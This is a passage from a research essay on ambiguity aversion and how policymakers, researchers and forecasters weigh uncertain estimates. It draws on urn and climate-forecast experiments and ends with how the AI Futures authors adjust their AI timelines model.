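All these bets depend on the probabilities people state, which might be systematically wrong. In their fifth experiment, Heath and Tversky avoided using stated probabilities. They asked 68 students to price each of 12 bets with a $15 prize. Some bets were about things that Stanford students were likely to know about, such as how many Stanford undergraduates live in university housing. Others were about the same things at a less familiar place, such as the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. For each bet that a statement was true,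 other students priced the bet that it was false.

Exactly one bet in each pair wins, so the two together always pay $15. Yet the median prices for the two sides added up to $17.50 for Stanford and $10 for Las Vegas. Across all the bets, students valued the familiar ones at $7.12 on average and the unfamiliar ones at $5.96, a premium of nearly 20%. They valued a coin toss for the same prize at $7. *Judged knowledge and ambiguity aversion* reports a similar effect with general knowledge questions, where the combined price of bets for and against an event depended on how much people thought they knew about its subject. In terms of source functions, people give the same probability more weight when it comes from a familiar subject.

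### When doubt changes the estimate itself

Heath and Tversky also questioned some of the evidence that people like unknown odds when a loss is likely and dislike them when it is unlikely. They asked people to imagine running a department at an insurance company and gave them a best estimate of 1% for the chance of a costly product defect. The scenario described some of them as confident in this estimate and others as very uncertain about it. In the confident group, 45% expected their next estimate to be higher than 1%, compared with 75% in the uncertain group. When the best estimate was 90%, 29% of the confident group and 58% of the uncertain group expected their next estimate to be lower.

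The added doubt therefore changed what people believed the odds were, as well as how they felt about them. People who avoid a vague 1% chance of loss may think it is more than 1%. Experiments with symmetrical urns or bags, such as those by Kocher and colleagues, are less open to this objection because players have no reason to think one colour more likely than another. AI risk estimates have no such symmetry. If a report gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and stresses how uncertain the figure is, readers may conclude that the chance is higher. An observer who looked only at their choices could mistake this for ambiguity aversion.

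### Ignorance by comparison

In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) proposed that ambiguity aversion arises when people feel ignorant because they compare an uncertain event with a clearer one, or themselves with someone who knows more. If so, people who consider the uncertain event alone should show little or no aversion.

In one of their studies, they replaced Ellsberg's two urns with bags of poker chips and asked 141 Stanford students how much they would pay for a ticket that might win $100. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes the study in detail. Students who priced a ticket for each bag offered an average of $24.34 for the known bag and $14.85 for the unknown one. Two other groups, who each saw only one bag and so could not compare them, offered about the same for either, $17.94 for the known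 bag and $18.42 for the unknown one.

Later experiments have not always reproduced this. Arlo-Costa and Helzner gave 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University a questionnaire that began with a single bag and a $55 prize. The average price was $15.33 for the known bag and $5.42 for the unknown one in one pair of groups, and $13.65 and $6.40 in the other. The researchers assigned whole classes to each version, so differences between classes may account for part of the gap, but it was large in both pairs. Dolan and Jones, in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, tested 93 people on events of varying likelihood and also found no support for the hypothesis.

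According to Arlo-Costa and Helzner, Fox and Weber defended the hypothesis in 2002 by arguing that people can make the comparison in their heads, so aversion to a single unknown bag does not refute it. That makes the hypothesis hard to test, because almost any result could fit it. Fox and Weber also argued that people judge the first item in a survey on its own and later items against it, so a preference for familiar subjects should grow as the survey goes on. But if so, the students at Carnegie Mellon should have shown little aversion on their first question, and they showed a lot.

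A larger online test had mixed results. In *An exploratory investigation of the impact of evaluation context on ambiguity aversion*, Güney and Newell (2019) ran separate sessions on buying and selling prices for imaginary bets with a $100 prize, with more than 350 people in each. Seeing one box at a time seemed to narrow the gap between buying prices for the known and unknown boxes, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For selling prices, they found no reliable difference. They also showed some people three extra boxes, each with more information than the unknown box and less than the known one, which lowered the price of the known box but left the price of the unknown one unchanged.

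Comparison with better-known odds probably explains some, but not all, of people's aversion to unknown odds. If so, where an AI risk estimate appears could matter as much as its wording. A national risk register might list an estimate for an AI-assisted attack beside flood estimates based on a century of records. An official may find the AI estimate weaker there than in a report about AI alone.

### Competence or control?

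People who bet on their own skill may like being in control of the outcome, whether or not they feel knowledgeable. Heath and Tversky cite an experiment by William Howell in which players had to hit a target with a dart and also win on a roulette wheel. Players could choose how much of the difficulty lay in each part, and 87% of their choices favoured skill over chance. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* (Goodie and Young, 2007) distinguishes two explanations for results like this. The control hypothesis is that people respond to whether skill can affect the outcome at all, while the competence hypothesis is that skill matters only to those who have it.

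Control explains little about bets on football or elections, since bettors cannot change the results. It matters more for AI, because developers can influence some of the risks that forecasters can only predict.

Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010), in *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, tried to separate the effects of competence and control from the effect of vague odds. In their first experiment, 47 students imagined playing for $100 and chose between a lottery with a 70% chance of winning and a quiz on pop culture, a subject on which students there rated themselves above average. A computer would pick either an easy set of questions, which 90% of students could answer perfectly, or a hard set, which 50% could. The average chance was again 70%, but 33 of the 47 chose the lottery. Feeling competent did not make up for the uncertainty about which set they would get, which had nothing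 to do with their own knowledge.

The second experiment offered 153 students a real $5 prize. They first took ten knowledge tests and received invented scores that averaged 60%. They then chose among three games:

- a game of pure chance, with odds of winning anywhere from 48% to 73%;
- a quiz with one question from each of the ten tests;
- a quiz with questions drawn at random from the tests, so that a student's chances were much harder to predict.

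Students needed 60% correct answers to win either quiz. Of the students, 58% chose the steady quiz, 26% the unpredictable quiz and 16% the game of chance. Students chose similarly on behalf of another person with the same scores, so private confidence in their own ability is unlikely to explain the result. They preferred games of ability, and among those games they avoided unknown odds.

The third experiment is better evidence that people avoid unknown odds than that they are drawn to bets on their own competence. In it, 250 students did a spelling task and then chose between a game of chance and two skill games, which could depend on doing the task again. The skill games drew 63% of the students, slightly less than the roughly 67% expected if they had chosen at random. Of these, 109 chose to compete against the average of all previous participants and only 48 against one unknown person,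 whose score was harder to guess.

Students who expected to score higher were also more likely to choose a skill game. Klein and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit the competence hypothesis well, because the hypothesis concerns bets that seem equally likely to win. Some of the students may have chosen skill because they thought it gave them better odds.

An AI researcher could be in the same position as the students with the pop culture quiz. If she is confident about what the next generation of systems will be able to do, but the harm also depends on an election or a foreign government's decision, her expertise may do little to make her comfortable with the forecast.

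### Losses

In all the bets above, people stood to win something, whereas AI risk concerns losses. A later study extended the competence hypothesis to losses, using hypothetical choices between events people knew much or little about. For gains, people again preferred familiar events. The researchers expected this preference to reverse for losses, but found only limited support for that.

For losses, feeling knowledgeable could shift people's preferences either way. If an event weighs more in a decision when people know its subject well, a familiar loss should seem worse than an equally likely unfamiliar one. But people who know the subject can take credit for avoiding a loss and blame bad luck if it happens, which could make the familiar loss seem better. The preference for familiar subjects is much better established for gains, so it may not carry over to AI catastrophes.

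For half the questions in Heath and Tversky's first experiment, the students chose between a matched lottery and a bet that their own answer was wrong. They bet against themselves 40.5% of the time, and this rate did not vary systematically with their confidence. Heath and Tversky concluded that people would rather bet on their beliefs than against them, but noted that people may simply prefer betting on one answer to betting on the other three together.

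An official who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% thinks one probably won't happen. Paying for a precaution is then a bet against the official's own best guess, because the precaution is useful only if that guess is wrong. With *p* at 5%, the formula for credit and blame implies that credit for a correct warning would have to be worth more than 19 times the blame for a false alarm to outweigh it on average. This extrapolates a long way from a result about quiz questions, but it suggests that felt competence could favour inaction even among people who accept the estimate.

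### Three readers of the same model

The competence hypothesis leads to predictions about AI forecasts that these experiments did not test. Suppose a model forecasts AI progress and the harm it may cause. A legislator, a machine learning researcher and a professional forecaster each read its results, then rank three bets that they consider 70% likely to win: one on a prediction of their own, one on a prediction by the model, and a lottery with 70 winning chips in 100. Because each person thinks the bets are equally likely to win, any preference among them reflects something other than beliefs about the odds.

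The legislator will probably rank the lottery first and their own prediction last. AI is unfamiliar to most legislators, and the model reminds them that other people know more. Backing the model also gives them some protection from blame, since they can say that the experts were wrong. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) found the effect in its title, which is consistent with this ranking, although the paper studied beliefs about economics. The ranking could reverse on political questions. A legislator who feels sure about whether a safety bill will pass may prefer their own view to any model's.

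The researcher will probably prefer their own prediction to the model's when the question is about AI capabilities. Heath and Tversky's fourth experiment suggests that this preference could persist even if the model were more accurate. It will probably be weaker for later steps in a chain of harm, such as how many criminal groups will use a new tool, because knowledge of AI helps little there. A researcher who built the model, or has spent weeks testing its assumptions, may feel as competent betting on its output as on their own judgement.

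The forecaster is the hardest to predict, because their expertise is in estimating probabilities and may not extend to AI. If they feel that this skill carries over, they should prefer their own all-things-considered estimate, though sitting on a panel with AI specialists should make them less willing to back it. Forecasters regularly find out how accurate they were, which might weaken the preference. But scoring alone may not remove it, since the students in the fourth experiment faced a scoring rule and still chose their strong subject. If the forecaster backs the model on the kinds of question where it has the better record, and their own judgement on the rest, that could count against the hypothesis, because accuracy would explain the choice without felt competence.

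## How do policymakers treat unknown odds and model forecasts?

Policymakers tend to avoid unknown odds when they bet, and they tend to give a model's forecast less weight than the opinion they already held. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015, neither of which concerned AI. The one with urns of coloured balls bears on discounting in choice, and the one with forecasts of global warming bears on discounting in belief.

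### Four urns

Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 people from 49 countries. They used the word "policymaker" broadly. The group included 43 climate negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups, universities and companies. Each person considered four urns:

- **Known odds:** 50 red balls and 50 black.
- **Coin flip:** all the balls are the same colour, and a fair coin decides which.
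- **Disagreeing experts:** one expert says all the balls are red and the other says they are all black. Both have excellent track records.
- **Unknown mixture:** 100 balls, red and black, in unknown proportions, as in Ellsberg's puzzle.

People chose a colour to bet on and compared each of the last three urns with the first. They could also say they were indifferent. A correct bet paid €50, but only one person in 50 played for real money. In a second experiment, 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan made the same choices for a €15 prize.

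The coin-flip urn offers exactly an even chance of winning. So do the other two, for anyone with no reason to favour one colour or one expert. Many people still preferred the urn with known odds:

| Urn compared with known odds | Policymakers preferring known odds | Policymakers indifferent | Policymakers preferring the other urn | Students preferring known odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 30% | 51% | 19% | 17% |
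| Disagreeing experts | 51% | 29% | 20% | 62% |
| Unknown mixture | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% | 70.4% |

The last row is the usual test of ambiguity aversion. Most policymakers were averse, but the share was smaller than among the students. Berger and Bosetti could only speculate about why. Two thirds of the students had taken classes on decisions under uncertainty, the policymakers were a more varied group, and the prizes differed between the two groups.

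Of the 41 policymakers who correctly treated the coin-flip urn as equal to the first urn, 22 still avoided the unknown mixture, so poor arithmetic cannot explain their choice. Some economists think ambiguity aversion is an arithmetic mistake, in which people dislike the unknown urn because they cannot combine two stages of chance, filling the urn and drawing the ball. The coin-flip urn tests this explanation because it has two simple stages with known odds.

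Policymakers' attitude to disagreeing experts predicted ambiguity aversion much better. Of the 41 who avoided the experts' urn, 34 also avoided the unknown mixture, compared with 12 of the other 39. When Berger and Bosetti considered both attitudes together, only the attitude to the experts still predicted whether a person was neutral towards ambiguity. This matters for AI risk, where the odds are unknown largely because experts disagree.

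Experience with numbers did not remove the dislike of unknown odds. Only 35% of the negotiators treated the coin-flip urn as equal to the known one, compared with 70% of the other policymakers, but about the same share of each group was neutral towards the unknown mixture. Training officials in probability might therefore improve their calculations without changing their attitude to uncertain forecasts.

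The experiment was limited because each expert in it was completely sure of an extreme answer, which real experts rarely are. Berger and Bosetti also accept that urns are far from the decisions policymakers make at work, where felt competence may affect their choices as it did in Heath and Tversky's bets. A negotiator who knows nothing special about an urn may feel expert on energy policy, so the urns could overstate how much that person dislikes unknown odds on a familiar subject. Most officials probably feel less expert on AI, so their choices about it may be closer to those in the experiment.

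### Climate forecasts

Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, surveyed 217 people at the same conference, about half of them negotiators. The survey had three steps:

1. Each person assumed that countries would carry out their existing pledges to cut emissions. They then gave the probability that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, between 2°C and 3°C, between 3°C and 4°C, or above 4°C. They also rated their confidence in these answers from 1 to 7.
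2. The interviewer showed them a possible path for global emissions up to 2100 and the warming that 30 climate models predicted for that path.
3. They gave probabilities for the same four ranges again, this time assuming that emissions followed the path.

About 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and 61% moved towards it. Another 18% did not change any of their four answers.

On average, people changed their answers only a little after seeing the forecast. The researchers measured the distance between two sets of four probabilities as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The average distance between people's answers and the models' forecasts fell from 0.41 before they saw the forecast to 0.32 afterwards, a weight of advice of roughly 22% ((0.41 − 0.32)/0.41). The second answers were closer to the first answers, at an average distance of 0.21, than to the models'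 forecasts.

More than 100 MBA students took a similar survey in Rotterdam while acting as national delegates in a simulated climate negotiation. They had prepared for months and began with much the same beliefs as the policymakers, but revised them further towards the model forecasts. About 25% adopted the forecast almost exactly. Unusual starting beliefs therefore do not explain the policymakers' reluctance.

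Bosetti and colleagues regard adopting the forecast as the rational response for anyone who is not a climate scientist and has no private information about the models. That standard is strict, because thirty models can share the same error, and a person who allows for this might reasonably hold a wider spread of probabilities than the forecast gives. But this general doubt would not explain why the policymakers stayed so close to their first answers, or why the students moved further.

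### Why the policymakers moved so little

Bosetti and colleagues give three possible explanations, one of which is confidence. The policymakers' median confidence in their first answers was 5 out of 7, compared with 4 for the students, and people who feel expert or powerful may take less advice.

The evidence for this is mixed. Among policymakers who were not negotiators, the more confident people were further from the models. Among negotiators and students, confidence made no difference. Negotiators with low confidence stayed further from the models than equally unsure people in the other groups, so something besides confidence was keeping them from the models. The link also depended on the method. Only 18% of the policymakers gave first answers that added up to 100%, and the researchers rescaled the rest. When they used the raw answers, the effect of confidence was no longer statistically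 significant on most of their measures. Confidence in one estimate is also narrower than felt competence, which concerns a whole subject.

The researchers also suggest that negotiators may hesitate to state a probability that conflicts with their country's position. First answers did vary with national interests. Representatives of emerging economies and climate-vulnerable countries gave a higher probability to warming above 4°C than representatives of rich countries did. Unlike the MBA students who played negotiators for two days, real negotiators answer to a government. If they held back, their second answers may partly reflect what they were willing to say, and their private beliefs may have moved further.

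The remaining explanation is that people answered an easier question than the one they were asked. The interviewer told them to take the emissions path as given, but some may have factored in their own view of whether the world would follow it. They could accept the climate models completely and still give an answer noticeably different from the forecast.

The same confusion could easily arise with AI. The expert panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Suppose an official accepts both figures, considers only these two scenarios and thinks rapid progress has a one in four chance. Her overall probability is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If someone shows her the 10% figure and she answers 4%, she seems to have dismissed most of it, although she has only added her own view on the speed of progress. Asking separately how likely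 each scenario is and how high the risk is within it would avoid the mistake.

Ambiguity aversion is not among these explanations, but the two experiments together allow a test of it, because the people who faced the urns had also answered questions about climate forecasts. Berger and Bosetti divided them by how close their later probabilities were to the models, which they took as a sign of skill with numbers. Among those close to the models, 31 of 39 were not neutral towards ambiguity, compared with 27 of 40 among those further away. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if people with strong feelings about ambiguity resisted models. The test is crude, because "not neutral" includes people who like unknown odds as well as people who dislike them.

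### Showing that the models disagree

The climate survey also compared three ways of displaying the forecast. Each had a box covering the central 90% of the models' predictions, with a line at the average. One showed only the box and line, another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model.

Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to give a second answer closer to the forecast than their first. Bosetti and colleagues conclude that this display could reduce the influence of prior beliefs. But the benefit appeared only when the researchers counted how many of a person's four answers had moved closer to the forecast. It was not statistically significant when they measured the total distance from the forecast. It also did not appear for warming above 4°C or among the students.

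Showing the disagreement did not make the forecast less believable. Policymakers rated its credibility at 4.6 out of 7 when they saw only the box and 4.8 when they saw every model. That is encouraging for AI, where a publisher might want to hide the spread of estimates for fear of losing readers' trust. But climate models' forecasts cluster, so readers can see where most of the dots lie. AI researchers' estimates of existential catastrophe vary so widely that a chart of them might not reassure anyone.

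Policymakers avoided the urn with disagreeing experts but tolerated disagreeing models, possibly because the experts contradicted each other completely while the models differed only by degree. Another possible reason is that only the urn tasks involved a bet.

### Conflicting experts and vague experts

Experts advising an official may disagree about a probability, with one saying 0% and another 20%, or they may agree that it lies between 0% and 20%. People react differently to these two kinds of uncertainty, even though the midpoint is 10% in both cases.

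Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, tested this with 61 engineering students in Paris, using imaginary losses of up to €1,000. The researchers found the certain loss that each student considered as bad as the gamble. For a 10% chance of losing €1,000, where the average loss is €100, the results were:

| What the two experts said | Equivalent certain loss |
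|---|---|
| Both said 10% | €146 |
| Both said between 0% and 20% | €221 |
| One said 0% and the other 20% | €102 |

The students worried more when experts were vague than when the odds were known, and less when experts conflicted. Baillon and colleagues think the students gave extra weight to the expert who sounded certain. An expert who puts the chance of the loss at 0% claims to know that it will not happen, while one who says 20% admits to being unsure.

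A second experiment in Rotterdam, with 61 students in the analysis, partly confirmed this. The researchers worked out the known chance that the students would have treated as equally bad as the experts' estimates. When the experts were vague, this chance averaged 16%, again well above the midpoint. When the experts disagreed, it did not differ reliably from 10%, so disagreement no longer made the students less worried than known odds would have.

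If officials react in the same way, they may be less alarmed by a hearing where one witness says AI cannot cause a catastrophe and another puts the chance at 20% than by a joint report giving a range of 0% to 20%. This reaction would also reward witnesses for sounding sure, and Baillon and colleagues warn that experts may exaggerate their certainty to gain influence.

Other research suggests that people tend to make more pessimistic estimates when sources conflict. *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* reports this tendency, and also that most people would rather deal with vague sources than conflicting ones. When sources conflict, people may feel that they have to pick a side and that the worse forecast is the prudent choice. *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, a brain-imaging study, cites earlier evidence that people distrust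 sources that contradict each other but trust sources that agree on a vague range. The two sets of results may be compatible if an expert's claim of certainty is what reduces worry. When neither expert claims to be certain, people may become more pessimistic.

People's preference between vague and conflicting odds can also depend on whether they compare the two directly. In the conference poster *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023), 240 online participants chose between a certain $5 and various lotteries. Two sources gave the chance of winning each lottery. In vague lotteries, both gave the same range, such as 25% to 75%, and in conflicting lotteries, one gave 25% and the other 75%. Participants chose the two kinds over the $5 about equally often, with a slight preference for the conflicting ones. When they had to choose between a vague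 lottery and a conflicting one, they took the conflicting one only 22% of the time.

Dan and colleagues suggest that people normally read conflicting reports as a range, with the truth somewhere in between, and that only a direct comparison with an agreed range reminds them that one source must be wrong. An official may therefore treat a dispute between AI experts as an ordinary range until a report with an agreed range appears beside it. However, the lotteries involved small gains, so they provide little evidence of how people would react to a disputed chance of disaster.

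### Insurers

The engineering students would have paid about 50% more to avoid the vague loss (€221) than to avoid the one with known odds (€146). Baillon and colleagues point out that differences like this could have large effects on insurance premiums. But the students were acting as customers. An insurer takes on the loss, so if it dislikes unknown odds it will charge more or refuse to sell. Berger and Bosetti cite earlier studies that found managers and actuaries averse to ambiguity, which suggests that the people who set prices also dislike unknown odds.

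An insurer also has a reason to be careful other than a dislike of unknown odds. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies that each pay €1,000 after an AI-related loss, and each policy has an independent 10% chance of a claim in a given year. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, and more than about 122 in only one year in a hundred.

Now suppose that the chance is either 0% for every policy or 20% for every policy, with equal probability. The insurer still expects 100 claims on average, but to be equally safe it needs enough money for about 225, because if the 20% figure is right, it is right for all the policies at once. Selling more policies would spread the risk if the odds were known, but it doesn't help here. Holding the extra money is expensive, so even an insurer that is neutral towards ambiguity would charge more for the second set of policies. A high price for AI cover, or a refusal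 to offer it, is therefore weak evidence of ambiguity aversion unless the insurer also says what probability it believes and how much money it must hold.

### Numbers in national security

Intelligence agencies often describe threats in words such as "likely", partly because they fear that a number would make a guess look scientific. If leaders dislike vague odds, a precise figure might also make them too willing to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 officials in American military education programmes. The officials read imaginary proposals, such as a mission to rescue hostages. Some read that analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in a certain building, while others read that analysts put the chance at 65%.

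Officials who saw numbers were no more willing to act than those who saw words. In a group of 199 who considered only the hostage mission, average support was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. In the main group of 208, who considered three kinds of mission, support was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be chance. But it was 0.92 points lower for the version of the hostage mission with middling odds. At most, these results show that numbers can make officials more cautious about some risky missions.

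This does not contradict ambiguity aversion, because in both versions the analysts stressed that their judgements were subjective and rested on incomplete information. Replacing "likely" with 65% made the wording precise, but the odds were still unknown. Likewise, a precise AI risk estimate does not make the odds known. The effect on policy could go either way, since the caution applied to whatever action was proposed. If the proposal is a strict AI law with a stated chance of working, numbers might weaken support for it.

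Officials were also less accurate when they made their own estimates in numbers. Friedman and colleagues asked the main group 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half the officials answered in percentages and half in words. Accuracy was scored by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, and the officials who used percentages did 14% worse. Their answers were more extreme, on average 26 percentage points from even odds, compared with 19 for those who used words. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the difference.

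Overconfidence is widespread among officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on more than 63,000 estimates from 1,894 officials from over forty countries. Statements they considered 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every estimate less certain. They did about as badly as members of the public who took the same surveys online.

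This makes the small movement in Paris look more like a mistake, because officials who are often wrong when they feel sure should gain from giving an outside forecast more weight. But no study has measured both overconfidence and the weight given to forecasts in the same people, and the climate negotiators may judge their own subject better than officials judge general questions. The surveys also tested quick intuitions. Friedman notes that other researchers checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found that the analysts were underconfident. Overconfidence also seems easy to reduce, since two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

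### When low confidence outweighs a high probability

Officials sometimes believe an estimate and still refuse to act on it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, describe how American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that the reactor was surely part of a weapons programme. But Hayden had found no other parts of such a programme, so he could offer this conclusion only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required an imminent threat. This is an example of discounting in choice, because the estimate's weak basis counted for more than its high probability.

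The decision had other causes too, and they show why "low confidence" is too vague a phrase. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide it into three questions:

- How reliable is the evidence behind the estimate?
- How widely do reasonable analysts disagree?
- How much would the estimate change with more study?

The last question helps to explain why Bush waited. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and spies could still learn more about it. In 2011 one senior CIA official put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan at 95%, and another put it at 60%. The evidence was weaker than in Syria and officials disagreed more, but President Barack Obama ordered the raid. The agencies had run out of ways to learn more, and each month of delay gave the people in the compound another chance to leave.

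Friedman and Zeckhauser also ran an experiment with 223 officials at the National War College in Washington. Each official read about imaginary decisions with a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that hostages were in a building, and a short answer to each of the three questions. Each answer influenced the officials' decisions in a distinct way, so they were not simply reacting to a general feeling of doubt.

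The distinction is useful for AI risk because an official who calls a 10% estimate too uncertain to act on may mean that the evidence is thin, that experts disagree or that a better estimate is coming. Only the last is a reason to wait, and only if the better estimate will arrive before the official has to decide.

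## How do AI researchers and forecasters weigh models against their own judgement?

Forecasters who build models of AI progress mostly stay close to the results, and their departures go in both directions. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is hardly converge, even after weeks of discussion. This evidence concerns AI itself, whereas the experiments with policymakers used urns and climate forecasts. But nearly all of it consists of stated probabilities and dates, so it can show whether people discount estimates when forming beliefs, but provides little evidence about ambiguity aversion, which appears when people choose between bets.

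### How the AI Futures model works

AI Futures became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. For the milestones it forecasts, the group publishes both the dates its model produces and an author's all-things-considered estimates, which adjust for whatever the model may miss. The gap between the two shows how much the people who know the model best rely on it.

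The model, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes, follows AI through four milestones:

- an automated coder, which can do all of a leading AI company's coding work;
- a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete as well;
- a top-expert-dominating AI, which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks;
- superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at those tasks.

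In the December 2025 version, the date of the automated coder came mainly from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and finds how long a task can be before an AI system's success rate falls below a set level, such as 80%. This length, called the system's "time horizon", has been doubling every few months. The model extends the trend until the horizon reaches the length that an author thinks an automated coder would need. It also allows for slower growth in computing power, for AI that already speeds up research, and for doublings that may come sooner each time.

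After that milestone, the pace depends largely on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. AI systems with better taste get more from each experiment, which helps produce systems with even better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find. In 38% of the simulations using co-author Eli Lifland's inputs, taste improved fast enough to outweigh this, so each doubling of research speed took less time than the one before.

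Each author supplies a range for every uncertain input, and a computer samples from the ranges over many runs, as in SaferAI's model of cyber attacks. The median is the date by which the forecast event has happened in half the runs. Only some inputs are based on data, and the group describes the others as intuitive guesses.

### Later for one milestone, sooner for another

In January 2026, Lifland's own date for the automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, while his date for top-expert-dominating AI was about 1.5 years earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. These are the main figures:

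| Forecast | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid 2032 |
| Automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, median | About mid 2036 | January 2035 |
| Superintelligence within a year of the automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

Lifland gave two reasons for the later coding date. The model assumes that the supply of training data keeps pace with better algorithms, and he thought data might run short. He also expected the model to contain mistakes that nobody had found. The group's previous model had given a median of December 2028 for a similar coding milestone. Lifland had pushed his own forecast back to 2030 for the second reason, and by late 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

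He chose an earlier expert-level date because the model covers the automation of AI software research but is known to leave out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up the later stages. His adjustments cut the gap between the two medians from about five and a half years to two and a half.

Lifland made a separate correction for each thing he thought the model got wrong, whereas someone who simply distrusted it as too alarming would have moved both dates later. But his final date for expert-level AI also fits partial discounting. In July 2025 he had put it at 2033. If he meant the middle of that year, his January estimate was halfway between his earlier view and the model's output, a weight of advice of about 50%. The policymakers at the Paris climate conference moved about 22% of the way. The comparison is loose because Lifland helped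 build the model and received other evidence in those months.

His earlier forecasts also changed with the group's models. Early versions of the 2025 model helped move his date for expert-level AI from 2035 to 2032. Later corrections to that model, and early results from its successor, moved it back to 2035.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, noticed that the December 2025 model clashed with his intuition that an automated coder was no more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model. He kept its median but widened the spread on both sides, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AI would still fall short of general human ability in 2050. He gave his intuition some weight because it had served him well, notably in a largely intuitive 2021 forecast of the following five years.

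By August 2026 Kokotajlo had moved even closer to the model. AI Futures had added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Both gave dates close to the one from time horizons, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. He accepted the model's date but moved it one month earlier, because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*, which pointed to an automated coder in mid 2027.

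Brendan Halstead, a third author, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by about ten percentage points, to 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. He said that unknown factors should move the median later. For the steps after the automated coder, he capped the length of some simulation runs because the model doesn't include faster chip production. He also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum length of six months, because real research may involve delays that an idealised model leaves out.

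### The judgement inside the model

The contrast between a model and its author's judgement is less sharp than two columns in a table suggest, because much of the judgement goes in with the inputs. The simplified version of the uplift method makes this easy to see. Let *u* be today's coding uplift and *U* the uplift at which an automated coder exists. If the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

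*t* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. They give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. Surveys of staff at Anthropic implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, even on the assumption that employees always exaggerate by the same amount. That figure shortens the wait to 15 months and moves the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because two researchers he respects, one of them Lifland, thought the true figure was longer. Choosing five months delays the forecast by half a year, and a reader who saw only the final date would attribute that delay to the model.

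A single input can greatly change a model's forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the AI Futures model for having 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's own. One of the 33 controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. According to METR, changing it could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and time horizons may be too poorly defined to settle its value. More parameters let a model include more of what matters, but its user may also have to guess more of their values. In August, AI Futures gave disagreement over the time-horizon trend as a reason for putting most weight on coding uplift.

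Two authors can therefore run one model and get different answers. In a reply to a reader in April 2026, published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland swapped his inputs one at a time into Kokotajlo's version:

| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| With a time horizon that doubles every 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| Also with a required horizon of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
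| Lifland's | November 2029 |

Two inputs account for the whole difference in model output, and the one with the larger effect is a guess about what an automated coder must be able to do. The two men's final forecasts were mid 2028 and mid 2030, about two years apart, and the inputs explain around 17 months of that gap. Lifland attributed most of the rest to "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading.

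Forecasters' impressions also changed their models' inputs over time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both authors had brought their dates forward by a year or more since December. Part of the reason was METR's new measurements, which implied that time horizons were doubling faster. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both authors also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner.

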